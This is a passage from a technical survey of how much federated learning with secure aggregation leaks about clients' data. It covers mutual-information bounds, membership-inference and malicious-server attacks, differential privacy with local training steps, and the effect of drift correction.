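Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measure leakage without choosing an attack. They use mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For FedSGD with IID clients and batches of size $B$, they prove that the aggregate reveals at most

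$$\frac{C\,d^*}{(K-1)B}+\frac{d^*}{2}\log_2\frac{K}{K-1}$$

bits about one client's update in a round. Here $C$ is a constant and $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which clients' gradients vary, which can be far smaller than the number of parameters. The proof relies on technical assumptions about the distribution of these gradients.

If the updates are normally distributed, the second term is the exact leakage. For each independent direction it gives:

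| Clients $K$ | Bits revealed to the server | Bits revealed to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | No limit |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.096 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.0072 | 0.0073 |

A participant learns more because it can subtract its own update from the aggregate, which leaves one fewer client masking any other client's update. When $K=2$, the remainder is the other client's update. In large rounds the leakage falls roughly as $1/K$, and subtraction makes almost no difference.

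To test the trend, Elkordy and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the mutual information for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Leakage fell as the number of clients grew, with both FedSGD and FedAvg, on IID and non-IID data. In a separate test with FedSGD, the quality of images reconstructed by gradient inversion fell as leakage did.

With more than 20 clients, the leakage per round was below 5% for FedSGD on CIFAR-10 and below 0.1% for FedAvg. The percentages differ mostly because FedSGD's is measured against the information in a batch of 32 images and FedAvg's against a client's whole dataset of 1,000. The number of leaked bits was about the same. By the paper's own estimate of the information in a photograph, 0.1% of 1,000 images amounts to one image per round, although the leaked bits do not necessarily form a recognisable picture.

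More local epochs increased the leakage, though less than proportionally. Elkordy and colleagues suggest that longer training fits a client's update more closely to its own data, which makes it easier to pick out of the sum. Lam and colleagues saw a similar effect when they separated clients' updates over many rounds.

Local training still has one clear privacy benefit because it reduces the number of rounds, and leakage grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds a client joins. By the time the model reached 85% accuracy on the digits, FedAvg had leaked 0.058% of a client's data and FedSGD had leaked 0.11%, even though FedSGD leaked less in each round.

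### Why a small average can hide a large leak

Mutual information is an average, and *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) stresses that it gives no guarantee for the worst case. For example, if only one keyboard user has typed a word, the other clients' updates can't hide it, however large the round. Elkordy and colleagues acknowledge such cases but consider them unlikely in practice.

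*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman et al., 2024) shows that large rounds can fail to protect clients even without such a gap. In the attack, the server sees only the sum of the updates from 60 to 90 clients in a single round of FedAvg. Given two candidate updates, it must decide which one a particular client contributed. To learn what the other clients' sum normally looks like, the server simulates 25,000 client updates on similar data.

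With a model of only 210 parameters trained on census records, both error rates could be as low as 0.5% at the same time. Increasing the number of clients from 60 to 90 barely helped. Errors were even rarer with a model of 7,850 parameters trained on handwritten digits.

These results are compatible with those of Elkordy and colleagues. If updates varied independently in all 210 directions, a sum over 90 clients would reveal about 1.7 bits about each client's update. That is a tiny share of the information in a dataset, but it can be enough to choose between two candidates, which takes only one bit.

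Ngo and colleagues also estimate how many clients would be needed. If a client may send any update up to some maximum length, the two most different candidates are at least $2\sqrt{d/(K-1)}$ standard deviations of the other clients' noise apart. A model with 7,850 parameters would need at least 31,000 clients to reduce this separation to 1, and a server would still choose correctly about 69% of the time. A model with a million parameters would need about four million clients, far more than the 5,000 or so in a large round.

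This test favors the attacker, however, because the server already has both candidates and the researchers picked the most distinguishable pair from thousands of samples. The candidates are also complete updates, and one person's record usually changes an update much less than replacing a client's whole dataset would. The result therefore doesn't show that a server could tell whether a particular person's record was used.

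*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) notes that secure aggregation does not limit what the released result reveals about people who donated cells to a study across several institutions. Its test relies on these donors tending to fit the result more closely than other people do.

### Secure aggregation in small rounds

Secure aggregation blocks attacks that need a single client's update, but not the super-client attack, which uses only the aggregate. Secure aggregation also makes it harder to tell whose data an attacker has found, but that anonymity depends on how many clients are in the round.

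An image recovered from the aggregate of 1,000 phones could have come from any of them, but with three hospitals there are only three possible sources. The image's content may identify the hospital if only one of them treats a certain disease. An attacker that is one of the hospitals can also rule itself out. Observing many rounds can weaken anonymity further, especially if the attacker isolates only the features it needs, as in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023).

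Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict whether heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information and that an attack, though difficult, could expose the other participant's private data. The project went no further. Secure aggregation would not have removed that risk, as it cannot in any round with only two clients.

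### A server that alters the model

The results so far assume that the server sends clients the intended model. A malicious server can alter the model so that the clients' contributions remain separable after averaging. *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tested such an attack on 100 clients with 64 CIFAR-100 images each. The server recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 images (83%) from the sum of the clients' updates in one FedAvg round, and identified which client held each recovered image. Earlier attacks recovered less than 1% in that setting.

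*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) likewise presents attacks that work regardless of the number of clients, even if the cryptography is perfect. Bounds and experiments that assume an honest server therefore don't limit what a malicious one can learn. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* argues that clients can easily detect a malicious server's changes to the model, but they would have to inspect the model before training it.

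### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn from the output, whether or not the super-client approximation holds. Let $A$ be a randomised training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one example. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

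Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon=1$ and a tiny $\delta$, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7. A test that wrongly flags 5% of non-members as members can then identify at most 14% of members, however well the attacker simulates the clients.

To achieve differential privacy, clients usually clip each example's gradient to a maximum length $C$ and add random noise. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. In one experiment by Elkordy and colleagues with 1,000 clients, the noise for $\varepsilon=10$ pushed accuracy below 50%, while the very small amount for $\varepsilon=5{,}000$ left it above 90%. The mutual information was below 0.05% in both cases. They take this as support for relying mainly on aggregation, but $\varepsilon=5{,}000$ allows probabilities to differ by a factor of $e^{5000}$,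 which is effectively no worst-case guarantee.

Secure aggregation can let each client add less noise, because the server sees only the sum and every client's noise helps to protect the others. When the aim is to hide a client's entire dataset, the client can take several local steps, because it clips its complete update once at the end.

Hospitals usually need to protect individual patients instead, and local steps make this harder. One patient's record can influence every step, so its total effect on the summed gradients can reach $\tau C$. Under a simple analysis, the noise must then grow with $\tau$. With existing methods, clients could either benefit from each other's noise but take only one step per round, or take many steps and rely on their own noise alone.

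*On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Heikkilä, 2024; journal version 2025) shows that clients can take several local steps per round and still be protected by all clients' combined noise. If the server received the noisy sum over clients after each of the $\tau$ local steps, all clients' noise would protect each sum, and standard methods would give the total privacy loss from releasing them. The server actually receives only the total of these sums at the end of the round. Adding up released results can't reveal anything new, so the same guarantee holds without clients having to communicate between steps.

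For all the noise to count, the clients' noise must add up to a suitable distribution, as Gaussian noise does. Skellam noise, which takes whole-number values, also works and suits the integer arithmetic of secure aggregation. The basic theorem also assumes that clients:

- hold separate examples;
- take the same number of steps;
- use the same learning rate and clipping limit;
- send their updates through an aggregator that reveals only the sum.

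The noise each client needs then falls as $1/\sqrt K$. With ten clients, each adds about 32% of what it would need alone.

This calculation assumes the attacker is the server. A participant knows its own noise and can subtract it, so the other $K-1$ clients must add enough noise to protect against a participant. With ten clients, each client's share rises only to 33%, but with two, each must add the full amount, so secure aggregation does not reduce the noise they need.

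Heikkilä compared one local step per round with one local epoch, at the same privacy level and for the same number of rounds:

| Data and model | Clients | Steps in one epoch | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, small convolutional network | 10 | about 11 | 16 points |
| CIFAR-10, linear classifier on pretrained features | 10 | about 19 | 4 points |
| US income data divided by state, logistic model | 51 | about 20 | 4 points |

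On CIFAR-10, clients that took one step per round needed roughly ten times as many rounds to reach similar accuracy. The benefit of taking more steps can persist when clients really differ, as it did on the income data. These gains are relative to private training with one step per round, not to training without noise, and the experiments deliberately limited the number of rounds. They also assumed an ideal aggregator instead of running a real protocol.

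A privacy guarantee for each patient does not hide facts about the hospital as a whole. An attacker might still learn that most of its patients have eye disease, because removing any one patient would hardly change the proportion.

### Does correcting drift help the attacker?

SCAFFOLD should make the super-client attack easier because it brings the aggregate update closer to the super-client's. The argument below is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result.

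In the toy case with two local steps, plain FedAvg moves client A by 0.19 and client B by −0.51. With exact corrections, they move by −0.19 and −0.17. The average of the corrected moves is −0.18, which is exactly the super-client's update, so an attacker misled by drift under plain FedAvg would infer the right pooled optimum.

The corrected aggregate also resembles each client's update much more closely, but to first order each update now follows the pooled gradient, so the resemblance tells the attacker less about an individual client than one might expect. The information that distinguishes the clients is mainly in their correction vectors $c_k$. A server that received these separately could learn about individual clients from them, so secure aggregation would have to cover the correction vectors as well as the updates.

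Even the average correction $c$ could help an attacker. Every participant receives it because clients need it for their local steps. If each $c_k$ is a full-batch gradient at the same shared model, then $c$ is the exact pooled gradient at that model. An attacker who knows the model could invert $c$ without simulating any local steps, so drift would offer no protection however long the clients trained. In practice, the correction vectors often come from different rounds or from averages along a client's path, so $c$ would only approximate the pooled gradient. Dilution would also remain, because the attacker would still have to separate all $N$ examples.

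The closest measurements are of FedProx, which also limits drift. In the experiments of Elkordy and colleagues, FedProx leaked 0.057% by the time the model reached 85% accuracy on the digits, compared with 0.058% for FedAvg. This suggests that limiting drift need not change how much the aggregates reveal about one client. It doesn't show whether correction makes the pooled data easier to reconstruct, because mutual information measures what the aggregate contains, not how easily a super-client simulation can extract it.
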